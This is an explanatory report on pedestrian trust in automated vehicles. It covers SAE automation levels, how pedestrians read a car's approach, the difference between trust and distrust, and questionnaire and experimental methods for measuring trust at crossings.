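# Pedestrian trust in automated vehicles: automation level and the presence of a driver

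## Who is driving, and what a pedestrian can see of it

Traffic psychology and human-factors research, the study of how people deal with machines, both cover pedestrian trust in automated vehicles. In an automated vehicle, a computer does some or all of the driving. Pedestrians trust such a vehicle if they expect it to act safely towards them when they depend on it and cannot be sure it will. Encounters differ mainly in how much of the driving the computer does and whether anyone sits in the driver's seat.

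A pedestrian wants to cross a street with two 3.5-metre lanes at a crossing without traffic lights. A car in the far lane is 40 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. If it holds its speed, it will reach the crossing in 4.8 seconds. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) uses a field measurement of about 1.58 metres per second as a benchmark for how fast people walk when crossing real roads. At that speed, the pedestrian needs 4.4 seconds to reach the other side, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to spare. If the pedestrian hesitates for longer than that, the crossing is safe only if the car slows down.

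If the car is going to stop 4 metres short of the crossing, with fairly firm braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 11.6 metres to brake. It can therefore hold its full speed until it is about 16 metres from the crossing and less than two seconds away. Until then, for nearly three seconds, it looks exactly like a car that will not stop. Anyone who steps out during that time is relying on an expectation about whoever or whatever is driving.

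### The SAE levels

The usual terms for who is driving come from the standards body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three questions are enough to tell them apart: who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who has to take over when the system cannot go on. The answers and example features below follow the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an American public education campaign about automated vehicles.

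| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must take over | Example feature | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | The person is already driving | Lane departure warning | Manually driven |
| 1 | The system does one, the person the other | The person | The person, at any moment | Adaptive cruise control or lane centring | Manually driven |
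| 2 | The system does both | The person, constantly | The person, at any moment | Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together | Semi-automated |
| 3 | The system | The system | The person, when the system requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur | Semi-automated |
| 4 | The system, within set limits | The system | Nobody | Local driverless taxi | Fully automated |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system | Nobody | None yet on the road | Fully automated |

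For engineers, the important line runs between levels 2 and 3. PAVE tells motorists that at level 2 they are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. At level 3 they are not driving, even though they are in the driver's seat. Under the simpler test in Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving. The group "semi-automated" includes both levels, which would be a poor choice for a legal text. It makes sense for pedestrians, who at either level see a person in the driver's seat who may or may not be in control of the car.

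The semi-automated cars that pedestrians meet are nearly always level 2. The best-known level 3 system was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which won German approval in December 2021. According to *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, it could run at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on designated stretches of motorway, where nobody crosses on foot. Mercedes-Benz dropped it in January 2026. Newer level 3 cars are still on trial. A Chinese joint venture of Volkswagen received a licence for road tests in Hefei in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

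SAE International assigns an automation level to the feature in use at a given moment, whereas the term "self-driving car" suggests a property of the car. A car can be at level 2 on one street and at level 0 on the next because its driver has switched the system off, with no change to its bodywork. Product names can mislead too. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is at level 2 because, as the Korean journalist 설 (2026) points out in *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, it needs a driver's constant supervision.

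The term "driver" is also ambiguous. The levels are based on the role a person is supposed to have, whatever that person is actually doing. SAE International gives the example of a motorist who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. This motorist is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. To a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, whether anyone is watching the road matters much more than who is supposed to be.

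Many manually driven cars can brake for a pedestrian without any action by the driver. SAE International leaves this feature, automatic emergency braking, out of its levels of driving automation because it acts only briefly, so a car with no other automated feature is at level 0.

### Mode, belief and occupant

The question "is that car driving itself?" combines three facts: the mode the vehicle is in, the mode the pedestrian believes it is in, and who, if anyone, sits in the driver's seat. Each can change independently. When a commuter lets a level 2 system steer through town, the system is on, pedestrians assume it is off, and someone is in the driver's seat. In a hidden-driver study, a concealed person drives the car, the participant believes a computer is driving, and the driver's seat looks empty. Researchers call it mode confusion when someone is wrong or unsure about who is driving.

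If participants wait longer in front of a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat than in front of an ordinary car with a driver, the experiment can't show which difference made them wait. The driving mode, participants' belief about who is driving, and whether someone is in the driver's seat have all changed, and quite possibly the braking style has too. To isolate the effect of belief, a researcher would have to show everyone the same car, with the same person in it and the same approach, and vary only what participants hear about who is driving.

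Six combinations turn up on real roads or are close to doing so.

| Who is in the car | Real vehicle | Who is driving | What a pedestrian can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver at the wheel | Any ordinary car | The person | A person in the driver's seat |
| A supervising driver | A Tesla on Full Self-Driving | The system steers and brakes; the person must watch and correct it | A person in the driver's seat |
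| A safety operator | Baidu's Apollo Go cars on test in London | The system; the operator can intervene | A person aboard, often with sensors on the roof |
| Passengers, but nobody in the driver's seat | A Waymo robotaxi on a ride | The system | An empty driver's seat and people in other seats |
| Nobody | A Waymo robotaxi between rides | The system | An empty car |
| Anyone or nobody; the car has no driver's seat | Tesla's Cybercab, built without steering wheel or pedals | The system | No place from which a person could drive |

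An ordinary car and a Tesla driving itself under human supervision look the same to a pedestrian, with a person in the driver's seat. Seeing someone there does not show whether the person or the software is driving, so the pedestrian's belief about that has to come from something else, such as roof sensors, a company's livery, the news or habit.

Completely empty cars are common in California. Waymo's cars there had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles they drove in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

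A vehicle can also move from one row to another while driving the same streets. In July 2026 Waymo was about to take the human supervisors out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By September the company was opening driverless rides to the public in three of those cities. Pedestrians there saw the person disappear from the cars within a few months, which is close to the comparison an experimenter would want when testing whether an empty seat makes people feel less safe.

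### Reading a car from the kerb

A pedestrian can usually see how a vehicle moves, no matter who, if anyone, is in the driver's seat. Its speed, distance and braking are motion cues, which many papers call implicit cues. Pedestrians use them to judge both whether they can get across even if the car does not slow and whether it is slowing for them.

The first judgement is gap acceptance, which *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes as the decision to take or refuse a particular gap between two approaching vehicles. The gap's safety depends mainly on how long the pedestrian needs to cross and how long the next vehicle needs to arrive. The critical gap is the smallest one that a pedestrian will accept. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they have to estimate it from many choices. If someone refuses a gap of four seconds and takes one of six, their critical gap lies somewhere in between. *Analysis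 and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* timed an accepted gap from when the pedestrian stepped onto the road until the front of the car passed the line they were walking on. On the street described above, a person who walks at the average pace and has a critical gap of four seconds will sometimes step out in front of a car that has to brake.

Critical gaps vary with age, waiting time, luggage, group size, the number of lanes, the weather and many other factors, including the car's speed. Counterintuitively, people accept more gaps in front of a faster car when the time to arrival is the same. This pattern appears both in the human data and in the simulated pedestrians of *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026).

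A likely reason lies in how the image of an approaching car grows. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) builds on the finding that the faster this image expands, the less willing people are to cross. For a car of width $W$ at distance $d$, the angle it takes up in the pedestrian's view is roughly $W/d$. At speed $v$ that angle grows at a rate of about $Wv/d^2$. Writing the time to arrival as $\tau = d/v$ turns this into

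$$\dot{\theta} \approx \frac{W}{v\,\tau^2}$$

so at a fixed time to arrival, doubling the speed halves the rate of expansion. A car 1.8 metres wide, 40 metres away at 30 km/h, grows by about 0.54 degrees per second. A car at 60 km/h and 80 metres away will arrive at the same moment but grows only half as fast, and so it looks less urgent. This is a trap for comparisons between human drivers and computers. If an automated vehicle approaches more slowly than a human driver would, pedestrians may take fewer gaps of the same length in front of it for reasons that have nothing to do with trust.

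The second judgement is whether a driver or a system is yielding, that is, slowing or stopping to let the pedestrian go first. Here the effect of speed tends to reverse. According to the literature reviewed in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), pedestrians take a low speed, especially close by, as a sign that the car is giving way. They also respond to exaggerated braking and to a car that stops well short of the crossing. In the human data used in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, people facing a fast car set off earlier when it braked earlier and stopped further away.

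In the example of the street with the 30 km/h car, early braking helps the pedestrian see that the car is stopping. If the car starts to brake immediately, 40 metres away, it can stop 4 metres short with a gentle deceleration of less than 1 metre per second squared. After two seconds it has slowed to about 23 km/h. A car that brakes late is still doing 30 km/h at that point, so the pedestrian cannot yet tell from its speed whether it will stop.

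Pedestrians can also get signals from the driver, who may make eye contact, nod, wave, or be looking down at a phone. A slowing car is already starting to yield, whereas a wave signals an intention to yield and is useful only if the person waving controls the car. The supervising driver of a level 2 car can wave someone across while the system controls acceleration and braking, but must step in if the car does not yield. When the driver's seat is empty, nobody can give these signals, which is why some designers put lights, symbols or text on the outside of the vehicle.

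*Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) suggests that pedestrians place a lot of weight on how a vehicle moves. After crossing in front of automated vehicles with five different exteriors, participants rated how important various cues had been to them. Yielding had the highest mean rating (4.60), followed by speed (4.48), distance (4.28) and time to arrival (3.80), all above every explicit cue in the questionnaire. These ratings reflect only what people think influenced them, but their crossing behaviour was consistent with the ratings. Whether the car yielded changed when people set off, and the exterior made little difference to how many crossed in front of it. Who is driving may still matter, because braking tells pedestrians a great deal only once it begins. Beliefs about the driver probably have the most influence before that, in the three seconds when the two cars look alike.

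### Where driverless cars run at the end of 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs most of the driverless cars that an American pedestrian is likely to meet. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the number of cities it serves at 14 at the start of September, and two weeks later 설 reported 15 cities and more than 500,000 rides a week. In mid-October the company opened its service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

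The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that it carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai and is running driverless tests on Hong Kong's airport island. The report's total of 30 cities includes places where the company only tests. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that the service returned to three districts of Wuhan in August, four months after a cloud failure had left cars standing in the middle of the road. In October, the carmaker Xpeng received a licence in Guangzhou for robotaxis that carry paying passengers, the last trial stage before full commercial approval.

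London is at an earlier stage. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reported the start of Apollo Go's tests there. The cars have safety personnel aboard, whom Lyft and Baidu hope to remove during 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Waymo is also testing in London and plans a driverless service in Tokyo for 2027.

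Cars with an empty driver's seat are part of ordinary traffic in San Diego and Shenzhen, but researchers in London or Tokyo still have to stage them, with a hidden driver or in virtual reality. Researchers also have to stage encounters with a level 3 car at a pedestrian crossing almost anywhere. *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust* is based on interviews with 36 people in China after they encountered a three-dimensional model of a Waymo car through a headset. Half of them had used a driver-assistance system before, but Waymo carries no passengers in China, so their views of the car came from a few minutes in a simulation and whatever they had already heard about such vehicles.

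## What trust means for someone outside the vehicle

The expectation that leads a pedestrian to step out in front of the 30 km/h car is a form of trust. Many researchers who study automated vehicles take their definition of trust from work on people who operate machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that work, treats trust as an attitude: a person expects some agent to help them reach their goals, although they are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

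Trust in this sense requires a goal that depends on the agent. A pedestrian who wants to cross needs passing cars to yield, but someone waiting at a bus stop does not. Trust also requires uncertainty, and little remains once a car has stopped and its passengers are getting out. Finally, the person must be vulnerable, meaning they could lose something if their expectation is wrong. In an encounter between a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian is nearly always the vulnerable one.

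Lee and See's word "agent" fits less well here, because they mean a person or machine that acts on behalf of whoever trusts it, as an autopilot acts for a pilot. A robotaxi acts for its passenger and for the company that runs it. It helps the pedestrian mainly by slowing down, which delays the passenger. Pedestrians who trust a robotaxi therefore expect a machine working for someone else to act safely towards them.

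Lee and See wanted to explain reliance, which for an operator means switching automation on or leaving it off. Pedestrians can't make that choice, have no say in whether the car is on the street, and may not know it is automated. They come closest to relying on the car when they step out in front of it.

Pedestrians also have less evidence than operators for judging an automated vehicle. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An operator can learn about all three over months, while a pedestrian sees a few seconds of performance and learns the rest second-hand.

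Trust between two people also depends on how each thinks the other sees them. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants operated a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. They could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to a supposed human operator, which was really the same controller. Participants who thought their partner was human were more likely to hand over the pump if they thought they came across as untrustworthy. When they knew the partner was automatic, this made no difference, and their decision depended more closely on how much they trusted it. Operating a plant with a partner is very different from crossing a road, but the result suggests that believing a car has a human driver may change which considerations matter to pedestrians, as well as how much they trust the car.

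### Trust and its neighbours

Lee and See use a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and stepping off the kerb is a behaviour. Studies of pedestrians also use several terms alongside trust, or in place of it, that mean something different.

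| Term | The pedestrian's question |
|---|---|
| Trust | Will this car act safely towards me? |
| Perceived risk | How likely is harm here, and how bad would it be? |
| Perceived safety | How safe do I feel at this moment? |
| Receptivity | Am I willing to share the road with automated vehicles in general? |
| Willingness to cross | Would I step out in front of this car? |

Receptivity also depends on when researchers ask about it. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2023), in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*, recall an older distinction between acceptability, a judgement made before any experience, and acceptance, a judgement made after it. Surveys of people who have never encountered an automated vehicle measure acceptability, even if their titles refer to acceptance.

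*Trust Us*, a short paper on two rival definitions of trust, links trust to willingness: people weigh trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and an intention comes out. A rough calculation shows how heavily the risk can count. Let $p$ be the probability, in the pedestrian's eyes, that the car will yield. Let $W$ be the cost of waiting for it to pass, and $H$ the harm if it does not yield and hits them. Stepping out pays only if

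$$(1-p)\,H < W, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{W}{H}$$

For someone who considers a collision a million times worse than a ten-second wait, $p$ has to exceed 0.999999. Real pedestrians don't calculate like this, and they can run or jump back. But the formula shows why someone who trusts a car a great deal may still sensibly let it go first.

Suppose a man crosses expecting the car to stop, but feels afraid the whole way. If trust is an expectation, his trust is high but his perceived safety is low. He thinks the car will probably stop, but it is heavy and close. The case is harder for Lee and See, who think trust is ultimately an emotional response that thinking influences but does not replace. On their view, his fear is evidence that he trusts the car less than he says.

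Survey data do not cleanly separate trust from perceived safety either. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, asked 212 people online about crossing in front of a level 5 vehicle. Their trust and safety scores correlated at 0.845, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the overlap comes from the wording, since the researchers defined trust partly as comfort at the thought of crossing, or of a loved one crossing. In the usual form of the test they applied, a scale should be more closely related to its own questions than to any other scale, and the trust scale narrowly fails (0.833 against 0.845). Safety predicted both people's general attitude to the vehicles and their sense of control over the crossing, while trust predicted only the attitude. Because the scales overlap so much, this difference is at best weak evidence that they measure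 separate things.

Crossing in front of a car is poor evidence of trust in it. A pedestrian who crosses on a green signal without looking at the traffic may be relying on the signal, the law or habit. The signal can also be a reason to trust the car, if she thinks that automated vehicles always stop at red. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, therefore varied driving style and signals separately, showing 30 people in virtual reality defensive, normal and aggressive driving at crossings with and without signals. Aggressive driving lowered trust, but traffic lights moderated the effect, according to the summary by Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023) in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*.

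In the third case, a pedestrian trusts an approaching car because he thinks a person is driving it, when software is. A researcher who asks him about his trust in the car will record a high score, but that score doesn't measure his trust in automation. He may or may not still trust the car once he learns that software is driving it. Any study of automated vehicles that people can't recognise as automated has this problem.

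### Three layers

Another review called *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) covered 127 studies in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. Hoff and Bashir sorted the reasons trust varies into three layers. *Factors Affecting Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a literature review, adapted these layers to pedestrians.

Dispositional trust is a person's long-term tendency to trust automated vehicles, whatever the vehicle or place. Age, gender and culture influence it. Situational trust varies with the surroundings, such as signals or other people crossing, and with the pedestrian's state, such as mood or attention. Learned trust comes from what the person knows. The Nottingham researchers divide it into initial trust, which exists before the person encounters an automated vehicle, and dynamic trust, which changes during encounters.

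The layers explain how one person can trust the same robotaxi differently on two days, or two people can trust it differently on the same corner. Their relative importance probably differs between pedestrians and users. Lee and See report that disposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous and matters less as a relationship develops. A passenger can develop one with a car over a commute, while an encounter at a crossing lasts only seconds. But a robotaxi company's cars tend to share software and look alike, so a pedestrian who has crossed in front of one has learned something about the rest, which isn't the case with human drivers.

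### What interviewees based their trust on

In *Examining pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles based on attributes of trust*, members of the same Nottingham group interviewed 18 men and 18 women aged 21 to 61. Each participant first went through five virtual street scenes in which a car with a visibly empty driver's seat stopped for them. The researchers then asked how each factor on a list affected their trust. They sorted the answers into eight themes, four about how well the system works and four about what they call automation morality. A second coder checked four transcripts and largely agreed with the first (kappa = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

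Participants agreed most about driving style. In the aggressive version, the car approached at 50 km/h, braked hard and stopped 1.5 metres from the crossing. In the defensive version, it approached at 40 km/h, braked half as hard and stopped 4.5 metres away. Thirty-four of the 36 participants said an aggressive style would damage their trust, many because they feared being hit. The researchers classed these answers under care and harm, meaning whether the car seems to take account of pedestrians' safety.

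Many of the other influences on trust came from outside the encounter. Twenty-six people judged a car's reliability by its maker's brand, and one reasoned that a well-known company would not risk its name on a bad car. Twelve mentioned news of accidents. Twenty-five cared whether the car would obey traffic law, and 17 of them trusted it more at crossings with signals. Twenty people trusted the car more when they could predict what it would do, for instance from text on its front. Fifteen found the car friendlier with a smiling face on it, while eight complained about unclear displays. Fourteen felt safer when other people were crossing too.

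These counts show how many people agreed with a point when an interviewer raised it, so they are weak evidence about what matters most. The car stopped in every scene, and the aggressive scene also added a voice message and two other pedestrians. Some of the labels fit poorly. The researchers took the moral themes from a list of human moral concerns, and "sanctity/degradation" is an odd name for a clearly worded display. Loyalty, also on the list, was not a theme for pedestrians, since people expect a car to be loyal to its passengers.

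Zhou's thesis, *Investigating pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (2024), turned the eight themes into a questionnaire for 436 pedestrians. Seven of them helped to predict initial trust: a general propensity to trust, reliability together with competence, predictability, familiarity, care, obedience to the law, and clear communication. The eighth theme, a choice between visual and spoken messages that the researchers called liberty, was not among the predictors, although 21 interviewees had said which kind they preferred.

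### Why more trust is not the goal

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the vehicle can do. Trust above that level is called overtrust, and trust below it is called undertrust. A campaign or display that simply raises trust may do harm, because it helps pedestrians who trust a car too little but endangers those who already trust it too much. Overtrust is also the more serious mistake, since a single case can kill, while undertrust mostly delays people and holds up traffic.

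Some interviewees described their own overtrust. Six said they would place too much trust in a car displaying "safe to cross". Five believed that automated vehicles would obey traffic lights under all circumstances. Another five would trust a car fully if several devices gave them the same message, and one of them thought it almost impossible for all the devices to be wrong at once. But if a sign on the car, a sign at the crossing and a watch all pass on the car's own data, an error in that data will appear on all three.

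Trust needs to match capability on average, but it also needs resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows differences in capability. Twenty-three interviewees said they would trust a car less in complex traffic or bad weather, which is good resolution if the car really does worse there. Lee and See also call for specificity, meaning trust that is tied to a particular function, mode or moment. A pedestrian cannot adjust their trust to whether a level 2 car's system is on, because the car looks the same either way.

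*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues) describes experience as vital to calibrating trust. But pedestrians learn slowly from experience when failures are rare. If a car failed to yield once in a thousand crossings, someone who stepped out in front of it a hundred times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it fail. They would have good reason to feel confident, but stepping out without looking would still be far too dangerous.

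A trusting disposition is different from overtrust. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

### Is distrust only a lack of trust?

Lee and See use "distrust" for what this report calls undertrust, which treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Others treat distrust as a separate attitude, so that someone can have a lot of both or little of either. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) summarizes the dispute. Supporters of two dimensions argue that trust goes with hope and confidence, that distrust goes with fear and suspicion, and that the two can coexist, as they did between Roosevelt and Stalin during the Second World War. Schoorman and colleagues reply that if the two are opposites, separating them adds little, and that researchers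 have merely measured trust with reverse-worded questions.

A pedestrian might trust a robotaxi to stop at a red light but distrust its ability to understand a police officer's hand signals. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity can account for this without treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, because the pedestrian can trust the car highly for one task and barely for another.

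The statistical evidence favours treating trust and distrust as two separate factors. The most common questionnaire on trust in automation has five negative and seven positive statements, and *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) notes that researchers often reverse the negative scores and add everything up. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), people rated videos of a chatbot or an automated vehicle that behaved in a trustworthy or an untrustworthy way. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted their answers much better than a model with one factor. Scharowski and Perrig point out that negative wording alone can produce such a split, because some respondents overlook it. A false second factor can appear even if only 10% answer carelessly. The 2024 results weaken this objection somewhat, since trust and distrust also related differently to people's positive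 and negative feelings. However, the same careless answering may affect questions about negative feelings.

If trust and distrust are separate, combining them into one score loses information. *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics* (2026) defines net trust as $T = \tau - \delta$, where trust $\tau$ and distrust $\delta$ are both between 0 and 1. A pedestrian with $\tau = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.7$ gets the same net score, 0.1, as one with $\tau = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The first has strong reasons both to trust and to distrust, perhaps from many safe crossings and a news report of a death, while the second has hardly thought about automated vehicles. Information about how the cars work might help the second pedestrian but have no effect on the first.

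Bonneviot and colleagues took the middle position that trust and distrust are distinct but dependent. They had 731 people separately rate trust, distrust, perceived safety and willingness to cross. Measuring trust and distrust separately is safer while the dispute is open, because researchers can combine two scores later but can't split a single score into two.

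## How pedestrians' trust is measured

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they either measure pedestrians' attitudes with questionnaires or infer trust from how pedestrians act when crossing in front of a car. The results of the two methods do not always agree.

### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire for pedestrians has 16 statements, three about trust and none about distrust. Deb developed it in a doctoral thesis, *Pedestrians' Receptivity Toward Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), from research on why people accept new technology. Deb, Strawderman and colleagues presented the same work in a journal article, *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess Pedestrian Receptivity* (2017).

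Deb wrote the statements to cover five ideas, namely attitude, trust, effectiveness, compatibility with existing traffic, and social norms (what people who matter to the respondent would think). In an online survey, 482 Americans rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Deb then ran a principal component analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together. The statements fell into three groups instead of five, except for one about mental effort, which fitted none of them. In the statements, "FAV" stands for "fully autonomous vehicle".

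| Group | Statements | Example | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | "FAV can correctly detect pedestrians on streets" | 66% |
| Interaction | 8 | "I would feel safe to cross roads in front of FAVs" | 48% |
| Compatibility | 3 | "The traffic infrastructure supports the launch of FAVs" | 38% |

Two thirds of respondents thought the vehicles could detect pedestrians, but fewer than half would feel safe crossing in front of one. The safety questions mostly measure what people believe about the technology, while the interaction questions measure how they expect to feel at the kerb.

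All three trust statements ended up in the interaction group, and none of them contains the word "trust". Respondents rated whether they would be comfortable if a loved one crossed in front of the vehicles, and whether they would advise family and friends to feel comfortable crossing there. They also rated whether they would feel more comfortable checking email while crossing in front of these vehicles than in front of ordinary cars. Only 24% agreed with this last statement. Agreeing with it raises a person's receptivity score, although checking email while crossing looks more like overtrust.

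In Deb's survey, safety and interaction scores predicted whether people said they would cross in front of a fully automated vehicle, while compatibility scores did not. Because the questionnaire and the crossing question were in the same survey, the result shows that people answer similar questions consistently, but not whether high scorers step into the road sooner.

*French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire* (2022) tested a translation on 584 people. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.932 out of a possible 1. Long questionnaires reach high values easily. If $k$ questions have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, alpha is roughly

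$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

so 16 questions reach 0.93 with an average correlation of only 0.46. A high alpha does not show that all 16 measure the same thing.

The French answers also fell into three groups, but the groups differed. Attitude, trust and effectiveness merged into one, and social norms formed another. When the researchers compared several structures directly, Deb's original five ideas fitted best, though one measure of fit missed its threshold. They recommend scoring the five separately. An "interaction" score from an American study and a "trust" score from a French one therefore come from different sets of statements and should not be compared. The two versions also gave different results for risky pedestrians. In the American data, people who reported more violations and aggressive behaviour on foot felt more confident about crossing in front of automated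 vehicles. The French researchers found no link between receptivity and self-reported behaviour.

Other researchers adapt trust scales that were not designed for pedestrians. Jayaraman and colleagues reworded a scale that Muir had developed for people who operate automated machines. Participants rated the vehicles from 1 to 7 on competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and faith, and the mean was their trust score. Because the scale has only six items, researchers can repeat it after every encounter, which makes it better suited to measuring situational trust than a questionnaire about vehicles in general.

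Words in trust scales written for operators of automation can change meaning when pedestrians answer them. An automatic controller is competent if it keeps a pump at the right rate, but a robotaxi that brakes for everyone near the road may seem competent to a pedestrian and hopeless to its passenger. Adapted scales can also leave out what matters most to people outside the car. Nordhoff and colleagues proposed a questionnaire for all road users that includes confidence in being detected by the vehicle, which they marked as irrelevant for drivers and passengers. They also kept "fear loss of control" for pedestrians, although pedestrians don't control the car. They have not yet tested these indicators as a scale.

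### What people do at the kerb

Crossing initiation time is how long a pedestrian takes to start crossing once the road ahead is clear. A short time may mean that the pedestrian trusts the next car, but it may also mean that they are in a hurry or decided to go before the last car passed. Researchers can also record how close the car is when the pedestrian enters its lane, or the passing time, the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Researchers have borrowed gaze as a measure from studies of drivers, who check automation less when they trust it more.

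The critical gap has to be calculated. In an example with invented numbers, 100 people each see six gaps in front of an ordinary car and the same six in front of a car they believe is driving itself.

| Gap | Crossed in front of the ordinary car | Crossed in front of the "self-driving" car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 3 s | 10 | 2 |
| 4 s | 32 | 10 |
| 5 s | 68 | 32 |
| 6 s | 90 | 68 |
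| 7 s | 98 | 90 |

A logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, describes how the probability $P$ of crossing depends on the gap $g$ in seconds:

$$P(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bg)}}$$

Fitting the curve means finding the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For the ordinary car they are about $a = -6.75$ and $b = 1.5$. The curve passes through one half where $a + bg = 0$, so the critical gap of the group is

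$$g = -\frac{a}{b} = \frac{6.75}{1.5} = 4.5 \text{ seconds}$$

The same procedure gives 5.5 seconds for the "self-driving" car, one second more than for the ordinary car. At 30 km/h, the typical pedestrian therefore wants the "self-driving" car to be 46 metres away, compared with 37.5 metres for the ordinary car. When the gap is five seconds, 68 people cross in front of the ordinary car but only 32 cross in front of the "self-driving" one.

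The shift also affects safety. At 1.58 metres per second, the brisk benchmark speed for people crossing real roads, a pedestrian crosses two 3.5-metre lanes in about 4.4 seconds. That leaves a margin of 0.1 seconds in a 4.5-second gap and 1.1 seconds in a 5.5-second gap. Someone who walks at 1.3 metres per second needs 5.4 seconds, so only the longer gap is enough.

The price is a longer wait. If cars pass at random at an average rate of $q$ per second, someone who needs a gap of $T$ seconds waits on average

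$$\frac{e^{qT}-1-qT}{q}$$

seconds. With 900 cars an hour ($q = 0.25$), this comes to 3.8 seconds for the shorter gap and 6.3 for the longer one.

Longer gaps in front of the second car don't prove that people trust it less. People also demand longer gaps in front of larger vehicles, for instance, so the two cars would have to look and move alike before the difference could be attributed to trust. The curve describes the group, not any one person. If half the participants had a strict limit of 3.5 seconds and the other half one of 5.5 seconds, the midpoint would be 4.5 seconds, although nobody had that limit.

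### Staging a car that drives itself

The cheapest way to study reactions to an automated car is to describe one to people. Deb gave respondents only a questionnaire, while Motamedi and colleagues first showed theirs a two-minute video about level 5 vehicles. Researchers can survey hundreds of people this way and learn what they believe about such vehicles in general. But respondents don't face an approaching car, so they can't react to its speed or braking and must guess how they would behave.

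In video experiments, researchers can show everyone a car approaching with exactly the same speed and braking, and participants press a button when they would cross. Because participants don't walk, they can't feel how slowly they would move. *Wait or cross?* cites an experiment by Liu and Tung in which 32 people watched recordings of real traffic. Older participants chose the same gaps as younger ones, although they would have needed longer to cross and had less time to spare.

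Virtual reality lets participants walk through simulated traffic, either wearing a headset or in a room with projections on its walls, and the cars can react to where they are. Researchers can repeat an approach exactly, test dangerous gaps safely, and record where participants look. Jayaraman and colleagues cite evidence that pedestrians react similarly in simulated and real traffic. However, trust matters only when people have something to lose, and a virtual car cannot injure them, even if the danger seems real.

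Hidden-driver studies use a real car on a real street. In one that Jayaraman and colleagues describe, the driver was disguised as a car seat, and pedestrians could generally tell from the car's movement whether it was going to stop. This method comes closest to an encounter with a driverless car, and passers-by need not know that they are in an experiment. Because a person drives the car, the method can show how people react to an apparently driverless car but not how well software drives. A human driver also cannot repeat an approach as exactly as a simulator can. Researchers have to ask afterwards whether pedestrians noticed the seemingly empty seat and what they made of it, and they cannot ethically expose pedestrians to gaps in traffic that are too short to cross safely.

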